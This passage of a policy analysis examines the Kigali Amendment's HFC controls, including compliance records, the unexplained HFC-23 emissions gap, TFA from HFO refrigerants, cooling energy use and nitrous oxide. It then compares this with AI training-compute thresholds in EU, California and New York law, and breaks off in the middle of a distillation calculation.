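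All but one of the industrialised parties met their first targets, as did nearly all the developing countries whose freeze began in 2024. In August 2026 the Ozone Secretariat still listed three countries as over their HFC limits for 2024. Cabo Verde had reported 108,546 tonnes CO2e against a limit of 38,791. Saint Lucia was 25 per cent over, though the parties had deferred its case, and Guinea was 2 per cent over. For 2025, 136 of 198 parties had reported. Samoa was 39 per cent over its limit, and Mali and Mongolia were also over theirs. EIA (2025) found more countries above their baselines, 14 out of 122, but some of its data came from 2023, before the freeze applied.

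These are very small markets. The three excesses for 2024 total about 128,000 tonnes CO2e, equal to less than 90 tonnes of HFC-134a.

Four other countries seemed to be over their 2024 limits until they corrected their data. Uganda first reported 94,318 tonnes CO2e and then 35,728, against a limit of 39,432. Mozambique cut its figure from 1,184,182 to 652,110, just inside its limit of 655,255. Eritrea took 21 tonnes off its total and finished 4 tonnes under, a margin equal to less than 3 kilograms of HFC-134a. Namibia cut its figure by about a third. All four corrections may be right, since small customs services make mistakes when they first report a new class of gas. But when a country's compliance depends on a revision of this size, its original records were poor, and other countries may have made errors that nobody has noticed because their reported totals were within the limit.

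Meeting a loose limit is also weak evidence of change. Developing countries as a group were well below their baselines in 2024, so most of them could have met the freeze without doing anything. The industrialised countries' record is more informative, because by 2024 most of them had to make a real cut.

### Projections with and without Kigali

Emissions lag far behind sales, so estimates of the warming the amendment will prevent come from projections. In a briefing, the Ozone Secretariat says it expects the schedule to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes CO2e of emissions by 2050, avoiding 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. In a draft of that briefing, it credits these estimates to a 2022 paper by Velders and colleagues, *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming*.

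Velders and colleagues first compared their older forecasts with emissions inferred from air measurements. HFC emissions had kept rising, to about 0.8 billion tonnes CO2e in 2019, but for 2017 to 2019 they were about 20 per cent below the forecast, mainly because companies were using much less HFC-143a in industrial and commercial refrigeration than the team had expected. The Kigali limits had barely started, so they cannot have caused the shortfall directly, although some companies may have been preparing for them.

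The team then projected emissions from recent trends in HFC use. One scenario added only existing national policies that were independent of Kigali, and the other assumed that countries would also comply with the amendment. The table compares both with the team's earlier projection without controls.

| Scenario | HFC emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes CO2e a year) | Warming from HFCs in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
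| No controls | 4.0–5.3 | 0.28–0.44°C |
| National policies only | 1.9–3.6 | 0.14–0.31°C |
| National policies and Kigali | 0.9–1.0 | about 0.04°C |

The last scenario avoids 0.24 to 0.40°C of warming compared with no controls, and 0.10 to 0.27°C compared with national policies alone. The popular figure of half a degree is therefore at or above the top of what this study supports, and it includes the effect of laws that some governments had passed anyway. The amendment's fair share of the credit depends on whether those laws would have lasted without a treaty. The American law of 2020, which closely follows the Kigali schedule, is especially hard to separate from the amendment.

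The range for 2050 is narrow in the Kigali scenario because the caps limit how much new gas countries may use, however fast demand for cooling grows. The amendment prevents a large increase in emissions, but they would still be slightly higher in 2050 than in 2019 and would fall far below that level only later.

Some of the Secretariat's other numbers are difficult to reconcile with this study. The Secretariat puts emissions at 1.45 billion tonnes CO2e for 2020, well above the 0.8 billion inferred from atmospheric measurements for 2019. Its estimate of 80 billion tonnes of avoided emissions also looks high. If the yearly saving grew steadily from zero in 2020 to 3.3 billion tonnes in 2050, the total would be about 50 billion. The larger number probably comes from a different projection.

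Estimates for the end of the century are bigger and less certain. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) estimates that the amendment will avoid 5.6 to 8.7 billion tonnes of CO2e a year by 2100. IGSD equates half a degree of warming with 420 billion tonnes, more than ten years of CO2 emissions. These totals depend mainly on how much HFC people would have used over the next 75 years without limits, which nobody can measure.

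The standard estimates of avoided warming also leave out HFC-23. According to IGSD, the treaty's scientific panel attributed 15 per cent of the heating from all HFCs in 2019 to this gas.

### Why HFC-23 needed its own rule

Factories make HCFC-22 by replacing two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine. In some molecules fluorine replaces the third as well, producing HFC-23. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), a report the parties requested from the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, puts this by-product at 1 to 4 per cent of HCFC-22 output when factories do nothing to reduce it.

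The consumption cap covers only the HFC-23 that companies make for sale, for example for fire protection or very cold refrigeration, not the HFC-23 that factories vent as a by-product.

Phasing out HCFC-22 does not solve the problem either, because the treaty's limits exclude HCFC-22 used as feedstock, nearly all of which goes into fluorinated plastics and related products. Developing countries have halved their production for other uses since 2012, but their production for feedstock has risen sharply. World output for all purposes was about 1.18 million tonnes in 2023, 15 per cent more than in 2019, and every tonne yields some HFC-23.

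The amendment separately requires countries to destroy HFC-23, a by-product from HCFC and HFC factories, "to the extent practicable". This duty has applied since 2020, or since ratification if that came later, and has no baseline or schedule of cuts. The treaty does not quantify "practicable", but in the projects it pays for, the Multilateral Fund takes it to mean emissions of one kilogram of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 produced, or 0.1 per cent.

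The quantities are large enough to matter. Factories reported generating 24,376 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023. With a GWP of 14,800, that is

24,376 × 14,800 ≈ 361 million tonnes CO2e

or about twice the yearly HFC consumption of the United States. Countries reported that they had captured or destroyed nearly all of it and released 959 tonnes.

### Checking the reports against the air

Scientists can test such reports because HFC-23 stays in the air for more than two centuries and spreads around the world. An international network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, measures it at remote sites far from any factory. The basic calculation is

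emissions = yearly increase in the air + yearly loss from the air

In 2023 the average concentration of HFC-23 in the atmosphere was 36.8 parts per trillion, 0.97 more than in 2022. Each part per trillion weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the increase was about 12,000 tonnes. HFC-23 has a lifetime of 228 years, so roughly 2,000 tonnes also broke down during the year. Factories and other sources must therefore have released about 14,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues estimate 14,200 tonnes, give or take 700, using a fuller model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and follows the gas between them.

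That is about 15 times what countries reported to the Ozone Secretariat. Those reports don't cover every source of HFC-23, so Montzka and colleagues also count what industrialised countries report to the climate convention. This still leaves 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes unexplained, or 169 to 189 million tonnes CO2e. The unexplained emissions are more than 1,300 times the combined excess of the three countries with open HFC cases for 2024.

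An error in the method is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. From 1995 to 2014, emissions inferred from air measurements and emissions expected from reports differed by only 700 tonnes a year on average. Between 2012 and 2024, a satellite that measures HFC-23 higher in the atmosphere found almost the same rate of increase as the ground stations. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres has also risen and fallen with the estimated emissions, as expected if most of the gas comes from the north.

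The error lies in the tonnes of HFC-23 that governments report, not in the gas's GWP. But the high GWP makes any error in tonnage matter more, since each unreported tonne of HFC-23 has the same CO2e as about ten tonnes of HFC-134a.

Estimates that rely on reports can be badly wrong. In its draft briefing, the Ozone Secretariat put HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production at 0.03 per cent of the world's HFC emissions in 2020, a share taken from a modelling study. That share of the Secretariat's total is about 29 tonnes of gas. Air measurements imply that all sources emitted well over 14,000 tonnes of HFC-23 that year.

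### Where the missing gas may come from

The gap was negligible in 2014 but grew to about 15,000 tonnes within four or five years, while a few developing countries were reporting large increases in their destruction of HFC-23. Until then, carbon-credit projects had paid for much of the destruction and had it verified. The timing suggests that some of the destruction reported later did not happen. If that explained the whole gap, about half of the 23,000 tonnes that countries reported destroying or reusing in 2023 would have escaped.

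Montzka and colleagues are more cautious. They note that factories must be destroying much of their HFC-23, because the air would otherwise contain more of it. Emissions in 2023 were 1.1 per cent of HCFC-22 output, about half of what they would have been if factories had released all of the gas. They were 16 per cent below the peak of 2018 and 2019, even though HCFC-22 production had grown. The Kigali duty may have contributed to this. Still, 1.1 per cent is 11 times the level that the Multilateral Fund regards as practicable.

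Measurements closer to the factories show where part of the gas comes from. Scientists at Gosan, a station on the South Korean island of Jeju, compare the HFC-23 in arriving air with the wind's path. They estimate that eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes in 2023, give or take 700. China reported about 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference of 4,700 tonnes accounts for about 40 per cent of the global gap, give or take 10 percentage points. Eastern China emitted 8,000 tonnes in 2019, and the decline in its emissions explains about 80 per cent of the fall in world emissions since then.

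The two Koreas, western Japan, north-western Europe and Australia together account for only 2 to 4 per cent of the gap. China is the obvious place to look for the rest because its factories generate 79 per cent of the HFC-23 that countries report. But Gosan receives air from only part of China, and researchers cannot use its measurements to identify a factory or to distinguish a false report from an overlooked source.

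This leaves more than 6,000 tonnes that nobody has traced to a region. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States all generate HFC-23, and none has had an emissions estimate based on air measurements since 2019. India reported zero emissions for 2024. Together, the five countries generate about 1,700 tonnes, or 7 per cent of the reported total, so releasing all of it would account for only about a quarter of the untraced amount. The rest would have to come from other parts of China, from factories that generate more HFC-23 than they report, or from a source that nobody has identified.

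The treaty's other expert panel, which advises on industry and technology, has looked for such a source. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Source of HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| By-product from HCFC and HFC factories, as reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Production of two raw materials for fluorinated plastics | 100–1,000 |
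| Other fluorochemical production | about 70 |
| HFC-23 used as feedstock | about 26 |
| Impurity in HCFC-22 leaking from old equipment | about 27 |
| All known industrial sources and uses, including some not listed here | 1,500–3,500 |
| Emissions inferred from the air, 2024 | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

Some other fluorinated gases break down into HFC-23 in the air. Laboratory studies published after the scientific panel's 2024 report halved the upper bound on this source to about 200 tonnes a year.

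Emissions were about 14,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024, so the decline after 2019 has stopped. The 2024 figure comes from the treaty's new scientific assessment. The executive summary is out and the full text is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel puts the unexplained amount at about 10,000 tonnes, or 148 million tonnes CO2e. Its figure is lower than the scientists' mainly because it counts more of the minor sources. The panel found no new source since 2015, and no change in production methods, that could account for the unexplained amount, so it questions whether the reports to the Secretariat are complete. Average emissions per factory vary widely between countries for reasons the panel could not explain, and it could not confirm that all governments calculate them the same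 way.

### What the parties have done about the gap

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have been asking the two panels about HFC-23 since 2023. According to IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the talks on HFC-23 were among the most heated at the parties' 2024 meeting. A year later, in *Decision XXXVII/2*, the parties requested another update and invited countries with HCFC-22 factories to explain how they estimate their emissions, if they had not already done so. Only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information.

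The parties again chose voluntary measures when they met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they encouraged countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, and any related analysis, and asked the scientific panel to work further on the inconsistencies.

Delegates also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South. Stations near the unmonitored factories would be the most direct way to trace the missing gas. Delegates agreed that the issue was important but not on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries, and they adopted no decision. The scientific panel will therefore have to rely largely on existing stations for its next analysis, and these can locate less than half of the world's HFC-23 emissions.

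## Harms that CO2-equivalent tonnes leave out

Better monitoring could close the gap in reported HFC-23 tonnes, but the Kigali limits would leave out other harms even if every report were accurate. One of these resembles the problem that delegates wrote the amendment to fix. Industry had responded to the ozone rules by moving to HFCs, which scored zero for ozone depletion but warm the climate. Part of industry is now responding to the HFC limits by moving to HFOs, which cause very little warming, but some of them break down into an acid that stays in water more or less permanently.

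A cap on weighted tonnes can miss harm in three ways, each with a different remedy. A listed gas may have the wrong weight, as HFC-143a does now that scientists have raised its GWP by 30 per cent, and the parties can correct that by adjustment. A harmful gas may be missing from the list, as nitrous oxide is, and adding it requires an amendment. Or a gas may do a kind of harm that the unit does not measure, as some HFOs do. Correcting its GWP or adding it to the list would not address that harm, so the parties have to set a separate limit or leave it to other laws.

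### How HFOs form trifluoroacetic acid

Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is a small molecule made of a carbon atom with three fluorine atoms, attached to an acid group. It dissolves easily in water, and no known natural process breaks it down at a significant rate. It comes from refrigerants, pesticides, medicines and chemical plants.

Almost every molecule of HFO-1234yf, the usual refrigerant in new cars, ends up as TFA. It contains a carbon atom with three fluorines. Reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere attack its double bond within about 12 days on average, leaving a compound that reacts with cloud water to form TFA, which then falls in rain. HFC-134a contains the same group, but most of its molecules split between the two carbon atoms, and only about 7 to 20 per cent form TFA. HFC-32 and propane lack the group and form none. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*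 (2026), from the treaty's advisers on industry and technology, notes that another HFO, HFO-1336mzz(Z), does not produce significant amounts.

The table applies these yields to 100 tonnes of four refrigerants, assuming that all the gas escapes.

| Refrigerant (100 tonnes of each) | Warming (tonnes CO2e) | Counted under the HFC cap (tonnes CO2e) | TFA formed (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a | 143,000 | 143,000 | 8–22 |
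| HFC-32 | 67,500 | 67,500 | 0 |
| HFO-1234yf | 400 | 0 | about 100 |
| Propane | 300 | 0 | 0 |

A car maker that replaces HFC-134a with the same mass of HFO-1234yf cuts the refrigerant's warming effect by more than 99 per cent but produces roughly 4 to 13 times as much trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Adding HFOs to Annex F would do little to limit TFA, because HFO-1234yf has a GWP of only 4, so a party that gave up one tonne of HFC-134a could use more than 350 tonnes of HFO-1234yf instead. The parties also could not include TFA in the existing weights, because there is no accepted way to convert tonnes of TFA in water into tonnes of CO2 in the air.

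### Whether TFA is dangerous

German authorities sent the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a proposal to classify TFA as hazardous in May 2025, according to BfR, Germany's institute for risk assessment. ECHA's risk committee adopted its opinion unanimously in June 2026, according to *RAC-77* (2026) from ISPRA, Italy's environmental institute. The committee recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction in category 1B, with the code H360Df, which means that regulators presume it can harm unborn children and suspect it can harm human fertility. Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant* confirms that the opinion is based on animal studies. The committee also found TFA to be persistent, mobile and toxic. The classification will not be binding until the European Commission turns the opinion into law.

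The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, which advises the ozone treaty's parties on health and ecosystems, has been much less worried. It reviewed soil measurements from China, a groundwater study from Denmark, ocean samples and monitoring of the Rhine, and concluded in 2024 that the risk to people from long-term exposure to TFA in surface water was negligible at current concentrations.

These two findings are compatible because ECHA's committee judged what TFA can do at some dose, while the effects panel judged the doses people now get from surface water. The disagreement is about how much weight to give future doses. If the world emitted a steady 100 tonnes of HFC-134a a year, the amount in the air would level off at about 1,350 tonnes, because the gas has a lifetime of 13.5 years. A steady 100 tonnes of TFA a year would add 1,000 tonnes in a decade and 10,000 in a century, and all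 of it would remain after the emissions stopped. A reassuring result at today's concentrations will therefore not hold indefinitely. PAN Europe's *Confirmed*, a statement by a group that campaigns against pesticides, relies on this point and cites a 2024 paper by Arp and colleagues whose title calls the accumulation irreversible and a global threat. The group concludes that policymakers must now ban every substance that emits TFA, but its argument rests on the EU's pesticides law and so does not cover refrigerants.

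TEAP raises a different objection, that the phrase "forever chemicals" leads people to treat all such substances like PFOA and PFOS, two older chemicals that persist, build up in living things and are toxic at very low concentrations. The objection is fair for most refrigerants and their breakdown products, which do not behave like that. But it does not address the concern of ECHA's committee, which is mobility. TFA passes through soil into groundwater, and ordinary water treatment removes very little of it.

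The effects panel reached its conclusion before the German proposal and the ECHA opinion. In July 2026 TEAP told delegates that the treaty's panels were considering all available evidence on TFA's toxicity, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). The parties have asked the panels to report the results in their 2026 assessments, including how much TFA is accumulating in ground and surface water.

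### European rules on persistent fluorinated chemicals

TFA belongs to a large class of fluorinated chemicals called PFAS, and the EU is considering restricting the whole class. ECHA's risk committee finished its opinion on the proposal in March 2026. Its committee for socio-economic analysis recommended restricting both manufacture and use in a draft opinion the same month, and took comments until 26 May. After the committees finish, the Commission can propose a restriction for member states to vote on. The EU told the other parties in July that it would make a proposal, which could include exemptions for critical sectors without alternatives.

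The most widely used broad definition of PFAS, from the OECD, depends only on molecular structure. With a few exceptions, it covers any chemical with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of certain types. HFC-134a, HFO-1234yf and TFA meet this definition. HFC-23 and halon-1301 do not, although they are among the most harmful gases that the Montreal Protocol covers. The OECD warns that the term does not indicate whether a compound is harmful. A ban based on the definition would therefore also match harm imperfectly, and it could push users back towards gases that the Protocol restricts.

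Aircraft makers may be an early case. They still use halon-1301 to put out fires in cargo holds and engines. Their only candidate to replace it in cargo holds is a mixture of CO2 and 2-BTP, a chemical that counts as a PFAS under most definitions. The UN's aviation body has withdrawn its rule against halon-1301 in the holds of entirely new aircraft designs, and industry representatives have told TEAP they intend to seek permission for new production of halon-1301. TEAP reports these plans without endorsing them. The industry had already spent 30 years failing to replace halon-1301 in these systems, so the proposed PFAS rules can explain only part of the delay.

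Makers of asthma inhalers face a choice between two propellants with opposite drawbacks. An inhaler that uses HFC-152a has about a tenth of the carbon footprint of one that uses HFC-134a. HFC-152a is not a PFAS under the OECD definition, but it counts towards the HFC cap. HFO-1234ze(E) has almost no warming effect and is outside the cap, but a broad PFAS ban could cover it. Developing an inhaler with a new propellant takes 8 to 10 years, and companies have already launched one in Britain that uses HFO-1234ze(E). ECHA's socio-economic committee did not examine inhalers in detail, so it left the decision on an exemption to the regulators.

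The need for HFOs depends on the use. *German agencies classify TFA as toxic substance*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), argues that users could quickly cut TFA from refrigerants because hydrocarbons, CO2, ammonia and air are already on the market. That is largely true of household refrigerators, where isobutane dominates the low-GWP options, and of many supermarkets, which are moving to CO2. But TEAP says flammability, toxicity or high pressure limits the alternatives in medium and large systems, densely occupied buildings and retrofits of old equipment. It warns that a broad ban without exemptions could slow the move away from high-GWP gases and delay heat pumps. Both agree that alternatives work in many applications, which suggests restricting HFOs use by use.

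So the HFC cap has partly repeated the failure of the ozone limits by encouraging users to adopt gases whose harm it does not count, although it favours propane and ammonia as much as HFOs. The harm is less certain this time, because by 2009 scientists could calculate how much each extra tonne of HFC would warm the climate, while nobody has established the level at which TFA in the environment would start to injure people. But waiting for proof carries a risk that it did not carry with HFCs, because TFA would remain after emissions stopped, whereas the warming from most HFCs would fade within decades.

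### Electricity used for cooling

According to the Ozone Secretariat, generating the electricity for many refrigerators and air conditioners causes more greenhouse gas emissions over their lifetime than the refrigerant they leak. This harm can be measured in tonnes of CO2e, but the Kigali cap leaves it out because the cap applies to the HFCs that countries make or trade, and this CO2 comes from power stations.

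Suppose an air conditioner holds 1 kg of R-410A and eventually leaks all of it. That is 2.1 tonnes CO2e. If the machine uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for 12 years, and the power stations emit half a kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity adds

1,000 × 12 × 0.5 = 6,000 kg, or 6 tonnes of CO2

Changing the refrigerant to the same mass of HFC-32 saves 1.4 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, but a new model that used 24 per cent more electricity would cancel the saving. Changing from HFC-32 to propane saves less than 0.7 tonnes, so a rise of about 11 per cent in electricity use would cancel that. As GWPs fall, the climate benefit of a new machine depends more on its efficiency.

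The parties at Kigali adopted decisions XXVIII/2 and XXVIII/3 alongside the amendment. They asked the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund to work out how to pay for maintaining or improving energy efficiency when factories change refrigerants, and asked TEAP to review the technical options. They did not make efficiency mandatory or add electricity to the calculated level.

There were good reasons not to add electricity emissions to the unit. A gas has the same GWP in every country, but emissions from electricity depend on the machine, the weather, the hours of use and the local power stations. If the grid in the example emitted a tenth as much CO2, electricity would add 0.6 tonnes instead of 6, and the refrigerant would account for a larger share of the total. No single figure for HFC-32 that included electricity could be right for both grids. Counting power-station emissions would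 also have extended the ozone treaty into the main subject of the climate treaties, and several governments had resisted such overlap even for HFCs.

The Fund was a more practical route because it was already paying factories to change their production lines. It set aside $20 million for efficiency in 2022 and another $100 million in 2024, along with $40 million for low-interest loans, whose repayments can be lent again. By mid-2026 it had approved $14.8 million of the 2022 money, $30.9 million of the $100 million and all of the loan money.

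In modelling cited by the Secretariat, compliance with Kigali cuts yearly emissions from cooling by 1.1 billion tonnes CO2e in 2050, and efficiency improvements cut them by another 2.2 billion. Those improvements result only partly from compliance in the modelling, and the treaty does not require countries to make them. National efficiency rules cover room air conditioners in 149 countries, but only 47 of those countries' rules also limit the refrigerant's GWP.

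Relying on funding also exposes the work to budget disputes. In May 2026 TEAP estimated that the Fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, including money for efficiency. Donors objected that TEAP had assumed countries would use as much gas as the rules allow, and asked for estimates based on actual consumption. In November the parties settled on $695 million, about half the low estimate.

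### Nitrous oxide

The treaty does not limit nitrous oxide, although the gas could be weighted on both of the treaty's scales. Its ODP is about 0.017, close to the 0.02 that the treaty assigns to HCFC-123, and its 100-year GWP is 273. The gas is stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where some of it turns into nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone in a repeating cycle much like chlorine's. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* ranks it as the most important ozone-depleting emission today, measured in ODP tonnes, because people release so much of it. It is also the third most important greenhouse gas. The Vienna Convention named it in 1985 as a substance that could modify the ozone layer.

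Listing those weights in an annex would achieve little by itself, because the treaty's limits are suited to gases that companies make and sell. Most nitrous oxide from human activity comes from farming, largely because soil microbes convert surplus fertiliser into it. A cap on consumption would cover the small amounts that companies sell for uses such as anaesthesia and whipped cream, but would miss nearly all the rest.

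*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* suggests starting with factories that make nitric acid, adipic acid and caprolactam, an ingredient of nylon. In 2020, such factories in industrialised countries alone released nitrous oxide equal to 47.4 million tonnes of CO2e, and existing equipment can remove more than 80 per cent of it. The parties could copy the rule for HFC-23 by requiring factories to destroy the nitrous oxide and using the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay. This would leave most nitrous oxide emissions untouched. Factories would be easier to monitor than farms, although the record on HFC-23 is a warning about relying on what factories report.

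The parties have not yet debated a limit on nitrous oxide. In July 2026 Lesotho called it the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's controls and proposed asking the treaty's panels for an assessment. Bahrain, with support from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and several others, objected that countries were already stretched by existing phase-outs and HFC limits, that their economies depended on agriculture, and that other conventions were better suited to the problem. Russia denied any connection between nitrous oxide and atmospheric ozone, a claim that contradicts the chemistry and the Vienna Convention. Switzerland replied that industrial uses could fall within the Protocol's scope, and the EU, Britain and South Africa joined it in welcoming further discussion.

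Some of these objections repeat what opponents said about HFCs in 2009. But supporters of HFC limits could argue that the treaty itself had created much of the demand for HFCs, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Neither is true of fertiliser. Lesotho withdrew its proposal so that it could consult other African countries, and said it hoped to bring the proposal back at a later meeting. The Ozone Secretariat does not list nitrous oxide among the main issues at the parties' meeting that November.

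## Where training compute and AI risk have come apart

Laws on the most advanced AI models also use a stand-in for harm. They measure training compute in arithmetic operations and impose extra duties above a threshold. Developers can now reach a given level of capability below that threshold more easily than they could when lawmakers set it, and no lawmaker has changed it yet.

### Why laws count training compute

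Nobody can test how dangerous a model is before it exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable substitute for such a test at the time, because it tends to rise with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

Scaling laws link training compute to capability. As developers use more compute, along with more data and larger models, a model's prediction errors fall smoothly. Its practical skills also improve, but less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the skill appeared only in versions trained with more than about 2 × 10^22 operations. A very large training run is therefore a warning that a model may have abilities nobody has seen before.

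Developers know roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

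A second estimate starts from the hardware. If 20,000 chips each achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, they need about 52 days for this run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends that developers report both estimates, since a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false report.

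Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

The EU's threshold is the lowest, at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. *Article 51*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, shows that the original text was still in place on 27 July 2026. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models,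 block market access*.

California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, sets it at 10^26 operations, counting any the developer later uses for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about a model on release and report critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

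New York has the same threshold, but its law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, according to the law firm Cooley's guide, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
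| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties above the threshold | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a report on each model, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a report on each model, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Safety framework, risk summaries | Safety framework, risk summaries, registration and a fee |
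| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these thresholds limits how much compute a developer may use, whereas a party to the Kigali Amendment may not exceed its HFC limit. New York's original law would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators removed that rule too. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market when it enforces the AI Act, but crossing the 10^25 threshold does not by itself keep a model out.

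### Better algorithms and cheaper answers

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance after t months is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/9)

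The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in 30 months. A capability that at first took 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take 10^25, the EU's threshold, two and a half years later. Soon after that, a developer could reach it without crossing either threshold.

*Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Such a chip can hold a model with roughly 30 billion parameters if the developer compresses them. Training a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^24 operations, about half the EU threshold. So models that probably fall below every current threshold can match the benchmark results of the leading models from about a year earlier, though they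 may do less well on tasks that the benchmarks don't cover.

The cost of using AI has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

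This does not mean that training compute for a given capability falls 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of getting answers from a finished model. That cost can fall while training compute rises, because a developer can train a smaller model for longer. Suppose that two models earn the same score:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token when used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
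| Larger model | 100 billion | 5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Smaller model | 25 billion | 40 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 0.5 × 10^11 |

The smaller model takes twice as much compute to train but a quarter as much to run. If the developer passes on the saving, reaching that score costs users a quarter as much.

Prices also depend on chips and profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up. The rate also varies between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a yearly fall of about 3-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 24-fold on another.

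If the training compute needed for a fixed capability really fell 13-fold a year, a threshold would be ten times too high after 11 months. If it halved every nine months, that would take 30 months. Cheap answers increase risk in a different way, by letting more people use a capability and run more copies of a model at once, which training compute doesn't measure.

### More computation at the time of use

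A model can also do better if its user lets it compute for longer. It can work through a problem in many steps before answering, or try several times and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20 per cent of the time, and a computer can check whether a solution works. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 per cent

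A model's attempts at the same problem tend to repeat the same mistakes, so extra attempts usually help less than they would if they were independent, and less still where the answers are hard to check. But the model's training compute is the same whether it makes one attempt or ten.

Erben and colleagues name this kind of computation, which OpenAI used in its o1 model, as one reason the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Until recently, most gains came from making that stage bigger. The laws count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but not the reasoning itself, which happens after training and which the user partly controls.

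Developers can keep a capable model below a training-compute threshold by using less compute for training and more for each answer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. The low end of that range is above the EU's threshold and the high end is above California's, but the model's actual training compute could remain below both.

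A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the extra computation every time the model answers, so using it is less attractive for a popular chatbot than for a few valuable tasks. The expense may not deter someone planning a serious attack, who may need to succeed only once.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student needs much less compute because it learns from worked answers instead of having to discover the same methods from raw text.

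Take a teacher with 400 billion parameters, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on them. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so

writing the tokens: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23

training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23

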